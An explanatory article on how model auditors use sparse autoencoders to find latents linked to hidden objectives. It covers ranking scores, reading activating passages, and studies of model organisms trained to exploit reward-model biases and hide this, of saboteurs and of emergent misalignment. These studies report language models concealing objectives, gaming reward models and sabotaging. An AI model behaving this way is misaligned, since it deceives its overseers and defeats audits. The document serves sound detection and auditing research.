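# How auditors locate suspicious features among millions of sparse autoencoder latents

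## Sparse autoencoders and the search problem in a model audit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity with a few active units from a large dictionary, and many of the units respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular bridge or a bug in a program. Auditors use SAEs to look for internal signs that a language model has a hidden objective. Even a small dictionary has tens of thousands of units, and the largest have tens of millions, so much of the work is deciding which few to look at.

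### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. This vector encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers and activation vectors with 8,192 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

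Auditors learn little from reading the entries of an activation vector one at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, started from the hypothesis that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors, and that it fits in far more directions than the vector has entries by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The team inspected 50 of the model's own neurons by hand and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. A sample of 50 SAE units was much easier to interpret.

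An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $a$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each entry of $a$ belongs to one unit of the dictionary, which researchers call a latent, and the size of the entry is that latent's activation. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row of weights per latent, $b_{enc}$ has one offset per latent, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

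$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Every latent has its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained both halves together by minimising

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term grows when the SAE reconstructs the vector poorly, and the second grows when many latents are active. $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents training from shrinking the second term by making activations tiny and directions long.

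In a small example, an SAE with three latents receives the activation vector $x = (2.0,\ 0.3)$. Each latent's encoding and decoding directions are the same, with an encoder offset of −0.3 and no decoder offset.

| Latent | Direction | Before the ReLU | Activation | Adds to the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 1.7 | (1.7, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
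| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.44 − 0.3 = −1.74 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The rebuilt vector is (1.7, 0), which is off by 0.3 in each entry, for a squared error of 0.18. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.85 and the total loss is 1.03. Setting the offsets to zero would rebuild $x$ perfectly, but latents 1 and 2 would both be active, at 2.0 and 0.3, and the loss would rise to 1.15. Training therefore favours the less accurate version with a single active latent. This gives an auditor a readable description of the vector but omits some of its information, and the omission can be considerable. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

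### Latent, concept and label

Many papers use the word "feature" for three different things. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. A latent is a numbered entry in the list $a$. The concept is what the texts that activate the latent have in common, if anything. The label is a short description of the latent, now usually written by a language model. In the paper's example, latent 42 activates on text about dogs and has the label "mentions of dogs". Training produces only the latent. The interpretability company Goodfire notes in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that latents come without any human-readable interpretation.

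Latents, their labels and the concepts an auditor is looking for can easily fail to match. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python function. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on divisions by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so they labelled it "code error" rather than "typo". They suspected that other latents cover other kinds of error. A single concept may also be split across several latents. Their smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven narrower ones. Some concepts have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

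In an audit, an SAE may have no latent for a hidden objective, because the objective may well be rare in the text on which researchers train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working latents before a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens gets its own. Without that latent, the model can still represent the concept by combining broader latents, but no single latent corresponds to it.

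Labels do not supply much structure either. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result of training and labelling as a "flat dictionary", with little to indicate how one entry relates to another. *VASAE* (2026), which proposes attaching names to latents during training, calls naming "a preliminary indexing tool". A latent labelled "deception" is therefore at most a place to start, because an auditor needs separate evidence that the information can be read from the latent, that the model uses it in a computation, and that changing the latent alters behaviour.

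### How large the dictionaries are

Outside auditors most readily use the SAE that Goodfire released in January 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It reads layer 50, and an average of 121 latents are active on each token, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Jiang and colleagues report that it has 65,536 latents, eight for every entry in the activation vector, and found labels for 61,521 of them. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, because Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents, counting both harmful ones and dead ones (those that never fire), according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. This is inconvenient for auditors, who may be particularly interested in the harmful latents, though Goodfire's model card invites safety researchers to request them.

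Other dictionaries are bigger. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses one with 131,072 latents on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with more than 33 million latents. The table lists these sizes and how long a person would need to spend one minute on every latent, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

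| Model | Latents | Hours at one minute each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | 1,100 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 131,072 | 2,200 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | 17,500 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | 70,000 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 559,000 | 280 |

At one minute each, a million latents take about 16,700 hours to read, or eight working years. Skipping dead latents shortens this somewhat. In the largest Claude dictionary, 65% of the latents did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones and about 100 working years of reading. One minute is also little time to study a set of passages and decide what they share. All of these figures are for one layer of one model.

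Restricting the search to a suspicious conversation still leaves many activations to examine. At 121 active latents per token, a 200-token reply produces some 24,000 activations, many of them from latents that track punctuation or grammar. The strongest activations are often not the informative ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five with the largest effect on the answer, ranked only 70th by activation across the prompt, and the one for California ranked 97th.

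### Audits with a known answer

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, including any hidden goals. Audits are hard to validate because when auditors find nothing wrong, the model may have no problems or the auditors may have missed them.

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known problem. In an auditing game, one team builds the model organism and another team, which hasn't been told the problem, tries to find it. The game can also include benign models to test for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an automated auditing agent together examined five models and identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging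 the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made the task easier than finding a hidden objective.

Most later work on SAEs in auditing refers back to the game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its target was a model trained to exploit reward models by doing whatever they supposedly score highly. A reward model is a second network that scores a chatbot's replies during training, standing in for human raters, and it may have biases that no human rater shares. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first trained the target on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate and mark down health advice that sends the user to a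 doctor. Further training taught the target to act on these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices chocolate in a recipe for onion soup has found a symptom. The objective connects this symptom with the model's other oddities, and Sheshadri and colleagues have evidence that such a connection forms. They rebuilt the target model on Llama 3.3 70B and left five biases out of the training that rewarded exploiting such biases. The rebuilt model still came to exploit those five more often.

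Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate the original target, and three found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but one game with four teams is too few to show how much any single tool contributed. The same people also cannot play again, since they now know the answer. Anthropic therefore built investigator agents, language models that carry out an audit with a set of tools and can start afresh as often as researchers like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds 56 target models for such agents. These models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, and all were trained not to confess. Anthropic acknowledges that behaviours implanted by researchers may not resemble those that arise by accident.

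Auditors have the strongest reason to look inside a model when questioning it fails. Marks and colleagues could sometimes get their target to reveal information about its biases by having it write the user's next message, which worked in 1.2% of samples, or write about the assistant in the third person, which worked in 11.4%. Both methods produced essentially nothing on the rebuilt target after it was trained to conceal its biases. Automated interrogation did no better, even when the interrogating model had been given the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues then turned to the Goodfire SAE.

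Auditors do not always have a suitable SAE. The training data for the SAE in the original game included the synthetic documents, whereas the data for Goodfire's did not. A developer can include such documents when training an SAE for its own model, but an outsider with only the weights cannot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that underperformed on purpose, left out SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long.

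### Four ways into the dictionary

An auditor with an SAE can rank latents by how strongly they activate on chosen text, read the passages that activate a latent, read its label, or search all the labels for a word or phrase. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, lets visitors explore the Goodfire dictionary in these ways. They can run a text and see the top latents for each token, search the labels, or open a latent directly.

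Ranking is the only one of these methods that narrows the field before the auditor has any idea what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues summed each latent's activation on the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's turn, across all their prompts and kept the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these, latent 30277, turned out to fire where the model applied its biases. A ranking doesn't show what the latents respond to, however, so someone still has to find that out.

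*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives an unusually clean example of ranking latents and then reading the text that activates them. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. They ranked latents by the difference between their activation on text where the objective shows and on control text where it does not. The passages that most activated the top latents named the brand or mentioned "signature mousse cakes". The researchers knew which prompts would elicit the objective. An auditor who doesn't know this has to guess which texts to compare, and a poor guess lowers the relevant latent's rank.

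Templeton and colleagues found their search methods much more effective once every latent had an automatic label, because they could take in a list at a glance. Labels also let auditors start from a concept and look for matching latents. An auditor who has read a few passages about reward models can search the labels for "reward" or "human feedback", find latents that the ranking missed, and rerun the suspicious conversations to see whether those latents fire. The auditor still has to read the text that activates these latents, because each label is only a language model's summary of a sample of that text, often written long before the audit and for a different version of the model. A wrong label can lead the auditor to miss the right latent or pursue a wrong one, and only reading the underlying passages will reveal the error.

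## Ranking latents by their activation on the assistant's tokens

To rank latents, an auditor chooses a set of prompts and the tokens at which to measure activations, combines each latent's activations at those tokens into one score, and inspects the highest-scoring latents. Choosing the prompts, tokens and scoring method takes most of the judgement, because changing any of them can change which latents rank highest.

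### Choosing the prompts

A latent can rank highly only if something in the conversations activates it. If a model adds chocolate to recipes but no prompt asks for a recipe, the latents involved may not activate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much the prompts matter. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions as well. They then ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning, using 44 questions that might elicit such answers and averaging over nine fine-tuned models. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000, adding the latent's direction to the activation vectors to see whether the behaviour changed, and selected the ten that controlled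 the misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", had ranked 10th by increase in activation.

The team then repeated the ranking, replacing the 44 questions with 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona latent fell to 58th, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who read only the top 20 would have seen one of the ten with the first set of prompts and none with the second. Reading the top 100 would have shown the same four either way. Auditors can therefore partly make up for less suitable prompts by reading further down the list, though in this case they would still have needed the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

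### Choosing the tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. A formatting rule called the chat template inserts special tokens that mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The string ends with the marker for the assistant's turn, which cues the model to write a reply, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In Llama's template, this marker includes a token that opens a header, the word "assistant", and a token that closes the header. Auditors should note which of these tokens they read activations on. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists the latents with the highest average activations on each token, using 1,000 samples and an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The top latent averaged 7.1 on the opening token but 0.5 on the word "assistant".

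Auditors like the assistant token because by then the model has read the whole request but written none of its reply, so whatever a latent encodes there can't come from the reply's wording. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, cite earlier work in which the activations just before the first word of a reply predicted the reply's emotion. In their experiments on Google's Gemma 3 4B, they read latents at the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". The last token before the reply supplied 18 of the 108 latents that survived their filters in an early layer, 83 of 225 in a middle layer, and 90 of 196 in a later one. This suggests that the position is worth reading mainly from the middle of the model onwards.

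Some latents, however, respond to the template itself and fire here in every conversation. In the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, latent 20505 was among the five strongest on the word "user", on the word "assistant" and on the token that closes the header, at about 0.47 each time. Such a latent would rank high in an audit of any version of the model, so its rank would not help the auditor. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by reading activations only on tokens that carry content. The assistant token may also come too early. A model that writes unnecessary decimal places may do nothing unusual internally until it reaches a number, halfway through the reply.

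Reading all the assistant-turn tokens covers that moment, but the latents may then reflect only what the model has already written. If the last word was "chocolate", a chocolate latent will probably fire whether or not a hidden objective put the word there. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic collected 1,000 transcripts in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave, and measured four latents related to awareness of being tested. Averaged over the prompt and the reply, the latents' activations modestly separated transcripts in which the model remarked that it was being tested from those in which it didn't. Anthropic points out that this is no evidence that the latents caused the remark, since they could be encoding it afterwards. Activations averaged over the prompt alone separated the transcripts less well, though still better than chance. This result is more useful because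 it provides some evidence that the latents helped cause the remark.

Auditors usually leave out the user's text because most latents that fire there describe the subject of the request, which the auditor chose. But if a hidden behaviour depends on a trigger in the request, they can miss the trigger's latent, which may fire nowhere else. Danilov and colleagues also found latents that, when amplified, returned the model to its ordinary assistant persona in the middle of a role-play, but only if the amplification covered part of a user's message. Some of what determines the assistant's behaviour apparently happens while the model is still reading. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues instead included every token of 50 prompts, keeping the 50 strongest latents at each token and narrowing the set with later filters.

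### Combining activations into a score

Let $a_{i,p,t}$ be the activation of latent $i$ at token $t$ of conversation $p$, and let $T_p$ be the tokens that the auditor has chosen in that conversation. The simplest score is the sum over all of them:

$$S_i = \sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} a_{i,p,t}$$

The mean is this sum divided by the total number of chosen tokens. Because that number is the same for every latent, the sum and the mean put latents in the same order. The order can change only if the auditor averages within each reply first, so that a long reply counts no more than a short one. The maximum is the largest single activation, and the frequency is the share of conversations in which the latent fires at any chosen token. The difference from control text is the mean on the audit prompts minus the mean on the control prompts:

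$$D_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{audit}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{control}}$$

Suppose an auditor runs 100 audit prompts and 100 control prompts and records the latents' activations on one assistant token in each. Latent A fires at 4.0 on all 200 prompts. Latent B fires at 2.5 on 60 audit prompts and 8 control prompts, so its average activation is 1.5 on the audit prompts and 0.2 on the control prompts. Latent C fires at 20 on three audit prompts and does not fire on any other prompt.

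| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum on audit prompts | 400 | 150 | 60 | A, B, C |
| Mean on audit prompts | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | A, B, C |
| Frequency on audit prompts | 100% | 60% | 3% | A, B, C |
| Maximum on audit prompts | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20 | C, A, B |
| Difference from control text | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | B, C, A |

Latent A ranks first by sum and last by difference, so it could well be a template latent. Latent B is the kind an auditor hopes to find, because it is far more active where the behaviour occurs. But when latents are ranked by sum, B falls below every latent like A, and a large dictionary may have more than twenty of those.

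Latent C is harder to judge. It may represent a hidden objective about recipes, if only three of the prompts ask for a recipe, or it may represent Finnish, if three of the prompts happen to be in Finnish. To tell which, the auditor has to read the three conversations, or write more recipe prompts and see whether the latent fires on those too.

No single score suits every kind of objective, so it makes sense to inspect a few top latents from several rankings. The one direct comparison of scores supports this. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents whose activity changed during a model's training. They combined activations by sum, mean, maximum and whether the latent fired at all, and tried two kinds of correlation with each. The sum with a rank correlation produced the highest share of latents that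 held up in later tests, but the methods tended to find different latents, so the team kept all eight combinations.

### Comparing with control text

Control text removes latents like A only to the extent that it matches the audit text. If the audit prompts are about cooking and the control prompts are about history, latents for food will rank high. The closest matches are the same prompt with two different replies, or the same text run through two models. Wang and colleagues did the latter, subtracting the original GPT-4o's average activations from those of the fine-tuned version. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the suspicious training. A developer has one, and so does an outsider who audits a modified version of an open model such as Llama.

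Even with a good match, a latent may respond to some detail of the prompts' wording. Danilov and colleagues, who compared Gemma as an assistant, as a role-play character and as a storyteller, checked for this by changing "You are" at the start of the role-play instruction to "You're" or "Respond as". They dropped latents that were no longer active in at least 40% of the samples. They also dropped latents that fired about equally often in every setting, and those that fired in too few samples overall. Together with a test of whether steering had a consistent effect, these filters cut 31,357 active latents in the middle layer to 225. Dropping latents that fire in too few samples is risky for an auditor, because it would discard latent C as well as noise.

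The latents whose activation fell most are also worth examining. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at these latents in the GPT-4o models trained on bad advice. An auditor looking only for increases would have missed the one that fell furthest, which the researchers named the "assistant persona" latent. It was the most active of all latents on the token that opens every reply, so an auditor who ranked the healthy model's latents by total activation on that token would see it first but probably dismiss it as one more template latent. When the researchers steered the misaligned models with it, the rate of misaligned answers dropped below 1% in every model.

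A large difference doesn't mean that the latent causes the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose a score that tries to estimate the effect directly. They sample the same model repeatedly on the same prompt and collect pairs of replies, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each reply they compute the loss $L$, which is lower the more probable the model finds the reply, and its gradient $g_t$, which gives the change in loss for a small change in the activation vector $a_t$ at token $t$ of the prompt. The attribution of latent $i$, with direction $d_i$, is then

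$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. The first factor measures how much a push along the latent's direction would raise the reply's probability, and the second how far the vector already lies in that direction compared with normal. If a latent is 4.0 above normal but a push makes the reply only slightly more likely, at 0.01 per unit, its attribution is 0.04. A latent 1.5 above normal with an effect of 0.2 per unit scores 0.3 and ranks far ahead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the prompt's tokens and subtract the result for the good reply from the result for the bad one.

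They tested the score on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 latents by attribution could steer the behaviour than of the top 100 by activation difference. They acknowledge that this is roughly what one would expect, because attribution estimates causal effect. The method's drawback for an audit is that it needs existing examples of the behaviour. It fits a later stage, when the auditor has noticed, for example, that the model added chocolate to an onion soup recipe, and can compare recipes with and without it.

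### The open replication and latent 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues ranked latents by the simplest of these scores, the sum of a latent's activations on the assistant token, and found latent 30277 among the top 20 in their rebuilt model. They took their prompts from the preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of replies to favour the one that exploited more biases, and they used no control text.

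In chats, the latent fires when the model gives a country's population in brackets, writes a number with a pointless decimal place, recommends a film, urges the user to vote or turns a contrast into a list. These habits have little in common except that the synthetic training documents describe all of them as things that reward models rate highly. The latent also fires on the documents' descriptions of these biases and on mentions of the "Oxford Study", their supposed source. The team concluded that the model had connected the habits with what it had learned about reward models from the documents.

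The team also ran the original Llama 3.3, without this training, on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chats on which Goodfire had trained the SAE. On these chats the latent is polysemantic. It fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, but also on text about machine learning and AI. The team suggest that its link to machine learning and AI may explain how it came to be involved in exploiting biases.

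It is encouraging that such a crude ranking found anything, especially with an SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. But the researchers knew the objective, so they could recognise a relevant latent, and they had drawn their prompts from the data used to train the model to exploit the biases. An auditor without these advantages would have had to search 20 latents, many of them probably like latent A, for one that seemed, from its activity in the original model, to be mostly about chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team uncover the objective.

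It is also unclear why the latent ranked so high on the assistant token, before the model had applied any bias. The model may prepare to exploit biases before it starts writing, or the latent may be fairly active there in any version of Llama. Running the original Llama on the same prompts and ranking latents by the difference in activation takes little work and would help settle this. Auditors would also need steering to show whether the latent contributes to the exploitation or merely accompanies it.

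### Concealing and confessing replies

An independent researcher later tried a matched comparison on the same model with the same SAE. The data used to train the model to hide its objective include 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher ran each reply through the model without the preceding conversation, averaged the activation vectors over the reply's tokens, encoded the average with the SAE and compared the two groups latent by latent.

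Testing this many latents produces false hits in large numbers. A statistical test at the usual 5% level will report a difference, by chance, for about one in twenty latents that have none. In a dictionary of pure noise, that makes

$$65{,}536 \times 0.05 \approx 3{,}277$$

"significant" latents. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A latent then counts only if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference, is below

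$$0.05 / 65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

This keeps the probability of one or more false hits in the whole dictionary at 5% or less. The researcher counted 43 latents that passed, all more active on the concealing replies.

The count may be slightly off, since latent 4028, one of the five that the researcher lists as passing, has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. But the threshold was probably stricter than necessary. Only 54 latents had p-values below 0.001, whereas 65,536 working tests would produce about 66 by chance alone. Presumably most latents never activated on any of the replies, so they couldn't produce false hits.

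Auditors who rank without any statistical test need the same caution, because the top scores in a long, noisy list look impressive even when they are due to chance. A simple precaution is to rank the latents on half of the prompts and check whether the same ones rank near the top on the other half.

When the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of replies, the effect disappeared. Both replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so including it dilutes the difference between them. Averaging the vectors before encoding them makes this worse. For example, latent 1 from the three-latent example in the previous section reads the first entry of the activation vector and has an offset of −0.3. If that entry is 2.0 on one token in ten and zero on the rest, encoding token by token gives an activation of 1.7 on that token. Averaging first gives an entry of 0.2, which the offset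 pushes below zero, so the latent doesn't fire. The researcher's code also treated the two groups of replies as unrelated samples, so variation between conversations counted as noise. Comparing the replies within each pair might have preserved more of the effect.

The meaning of the 43 latents is less clear. Two seem to track evasive phrasing. Latent 6725 fires on boilerplate such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and latent 53054 fires on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. An auditor could spot both habits by reading the replies. The researcher also ran the same replies through the original Llama and through the model at each stage of its training. The table shows the average activation of four latents on concealing replies minus their average on confessing replies. One of the four, latent 57634, did not pass the correction.

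| Latent | Original Llama | After synthetic documents | After preference training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The original Llama has no such objective to conceal, so any difference in the first column must come from the wording of the replies. Latent 53054 already shows half of its final difference in that model, and latent 57634 shows a larger difference there than in the finished model. Latents 6725 and 33404 barely separate the replies in the original Llama, which suggests that training contributed to their final differences. But latent 33404 separated the replies best after training on the synthetic documents alone, before the model had learned to conceal anything. The differences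 vary so much between versions of the model that it is hard to infer a mechanism of concealment from them.

The concealment latents also showed no difference between replies that exploit the biases and replies that don't, so a ranking designed to find the exploitation would have missed them. A real auditor would have trouble repeating the comparison because it requires confessions, and an auditor who had those would already know the objective.

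### Reading only the agent's own words

The choice of tokens matters even more when the assistant is one of many speakers. Yan and colleagues studied the language model Qwen3-235B while training it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. One game's transcript is about 50,000 tokens long and includes instructions, updates on the state of the game and the results of the model's tool calls. The team masked these and kept only the activations on the model's own output, so a latent for ultimatums counts only when the model issues one rather than receives one.

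They then combined each latent's activations into one score per game and correlated the scores with the training step. Several latents for empire and royal titles became more active over training, because the model had started writing like Napoleon. So did a latent for duplicate messages, which the model had a reason to send because it earned a small reward for each message. The researchers were more surprised that it also duplicated its private diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search of the transcripts confirmed both habits.

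The team used a second training run, in which the model failed to improve, as a control. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, but their latents had begun to diverge by the sixth. Most of the difference came from a single latent for using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The failing model never learned to use this tool properly.

To check the findings, the team gave language-model judges pairs of excerpts and asked which came from later in training. Descriptions based on single latents significantly improved the judges' accuracy in 9 of 20 cases, compared with 3 of 14 for descriptions from a language model's summaries of the games. Grouping similar latents helped further. The researchers did not repeat the analysis without the mask, so it is uncertain how much the mask contributed. The summaries covered the whole transcript and included broader patterns,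 such as alliances against Germany, that were missing from the latents' descriptions.

The SAE in this study was for a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which processed the suspect model's transcripts. An auditor can use this method without access to the suspect model's weights. But the latents then describe the text the suspect model wrote, so the ranking will not reveal an objective that leaves no trace in that text.

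## Reading the text that activates a latent most

To find out what the top-ranked latents respond to, an auditor usually runs a large reference corpus through the model and reads the passages that activate each latent. Interpretability tools collect these passages on a page for each latent. An auditor reading a page can often see a clear meaning within a minute, but this apparent meaning depends heavily on which passages the tool selected and which corpus they came from.

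### How a latent's page is built

Many current tools follow a design from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of SAEs on a very small language model. The team recorded every latent's activations on 100 million tokens. For each latent, they kept the passages with the highest activations and some with lower ones, trimmed each passage to the token of interest and four tokens on either side, and coloured the tokens by how strongly the latent fired on them. A histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength, and a number called the density gives the share of all tokens on which it fires.

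The page also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes, meaning those it makes the model more likely to write next. For an SAE that reads the activation vector between layers, a simple estimate of latent $i$'s effect on token $v$ is

$$w_{i,v} = d_i \cdot u_v$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $u_v$ is the vector with which the model computes the score of token $v$ in its final step. This estimate needs no corpus, so it is a useful check on the passages. However, it ignores every layer between the SAE and the output, and should be less reliable for latents early in the model.

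Neuronpedia lists "dashboard" as one of the labels for latent 20156 of an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The ten tokens the latent promotes most are all spellings or fragments of that word, with scores of up to 2.17. The reference corpus is 24,576 extracts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of text, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The latent's density is 0.003%, so it would fire about 94 times in a corpus of that size, and an auditor could read every one of those passages.

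Latent 84955 of an SAE on the newer Gemma 3 27B also has a label about dashboards, but Neuronpedia lists "VIDED", "Resol" and "tidy" among the tokens it promotes, none with a score above 0.41. The label could still be correct, since the latent may affect the output through later layers, but the auditor has to rely on the passages alone to judge it.

### What an auditor looks for

An auditor looks first at which token the latent fires on and what comes before it. The audited model processes text from left to right, so nothing after that token can affect the activation. If ten passages all mention a reward model, but only after the token, the latent is not responding to the mention, though it may be helping the audited model predict it.

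Some latents make sense only through their effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) describes one in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple theme, except that such a word would be likely to come next. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined latents of an SAE on the smaller Gemma 2 2B and judged about 15% of them easier to explain by their effect on the output. Auditors should take particular care with such latents, because a hidden objective matters for what it leads the model to write.

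A passage may also seem unrelated to the others because the tool has cut the relevant part. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students half an hour each to explore an SAE with a viewer of this kind. The students often asked to see the whole text instead of a snippet. When a user pasted a snippet into the viewer's test box, the latent's activations did not always match the original ones, because the missing text had influenced the originals.

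Many latents seem to fire less reliably when the passages that activate them are trimmed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) wanted to study only latents that had at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those passages after trimming. Together, these conditions excluded 51% of the latents in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. An auditor who sees no pattern in the snippets should therefore read the full texts before giving up on a latent.

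The best way to test a hypothesis about a latent is to write new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a language model do this for a latent that appeared to respond to the word "video". The model's sentences included some about music videos, and the results showed that the latent responds to recorded evidence rather than to videos in general. An auditor who read only the passages that activate the latent most could not have told the difference if all of them were about video evidence.

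### Strongest passages and samples from the whole range

Most pages open with the strongest passages, which can make a latent look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one if the reader sees only the top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and judged passages from each interval separately. For one latent that responds to Arabic script, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script when its activation was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active.

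In an audit, this difference can change the conclusion. Suppose an auditor is investigating the model that puts chocolate in its recipes, and a latent near the top of the ranking has ten top passages that are all about reward models. This looks like a breakthrough. But the latent fires 10,000 times in the reference corpus, and a full count would look like this:

| Activation | Firings | About reward models | Typical subject of the others |
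|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 6–8 | 80 | 60 | Exam marking |
| 4–6 | 400 | 80 | Exam marking, sports judges |
| 2–4 | 1,500 | 60 | Product reviews, credit scores |
| 0–2 | 8,000 | 80 | Reviews, rankings, prices |

Only 300 of the 10,000 firings, or 3%, are about reward models. The latent seems to respond to scoring in general, and most strongly to the scoring of chatbots. What the auditor would conclude depends on the sample:

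| Sample | Expected share about reward models |
|---|---|
| Ten strongest passages | 100% |
| Ten passages from each interval | 40% |
| Passages drawn at random from all firings | 3% |

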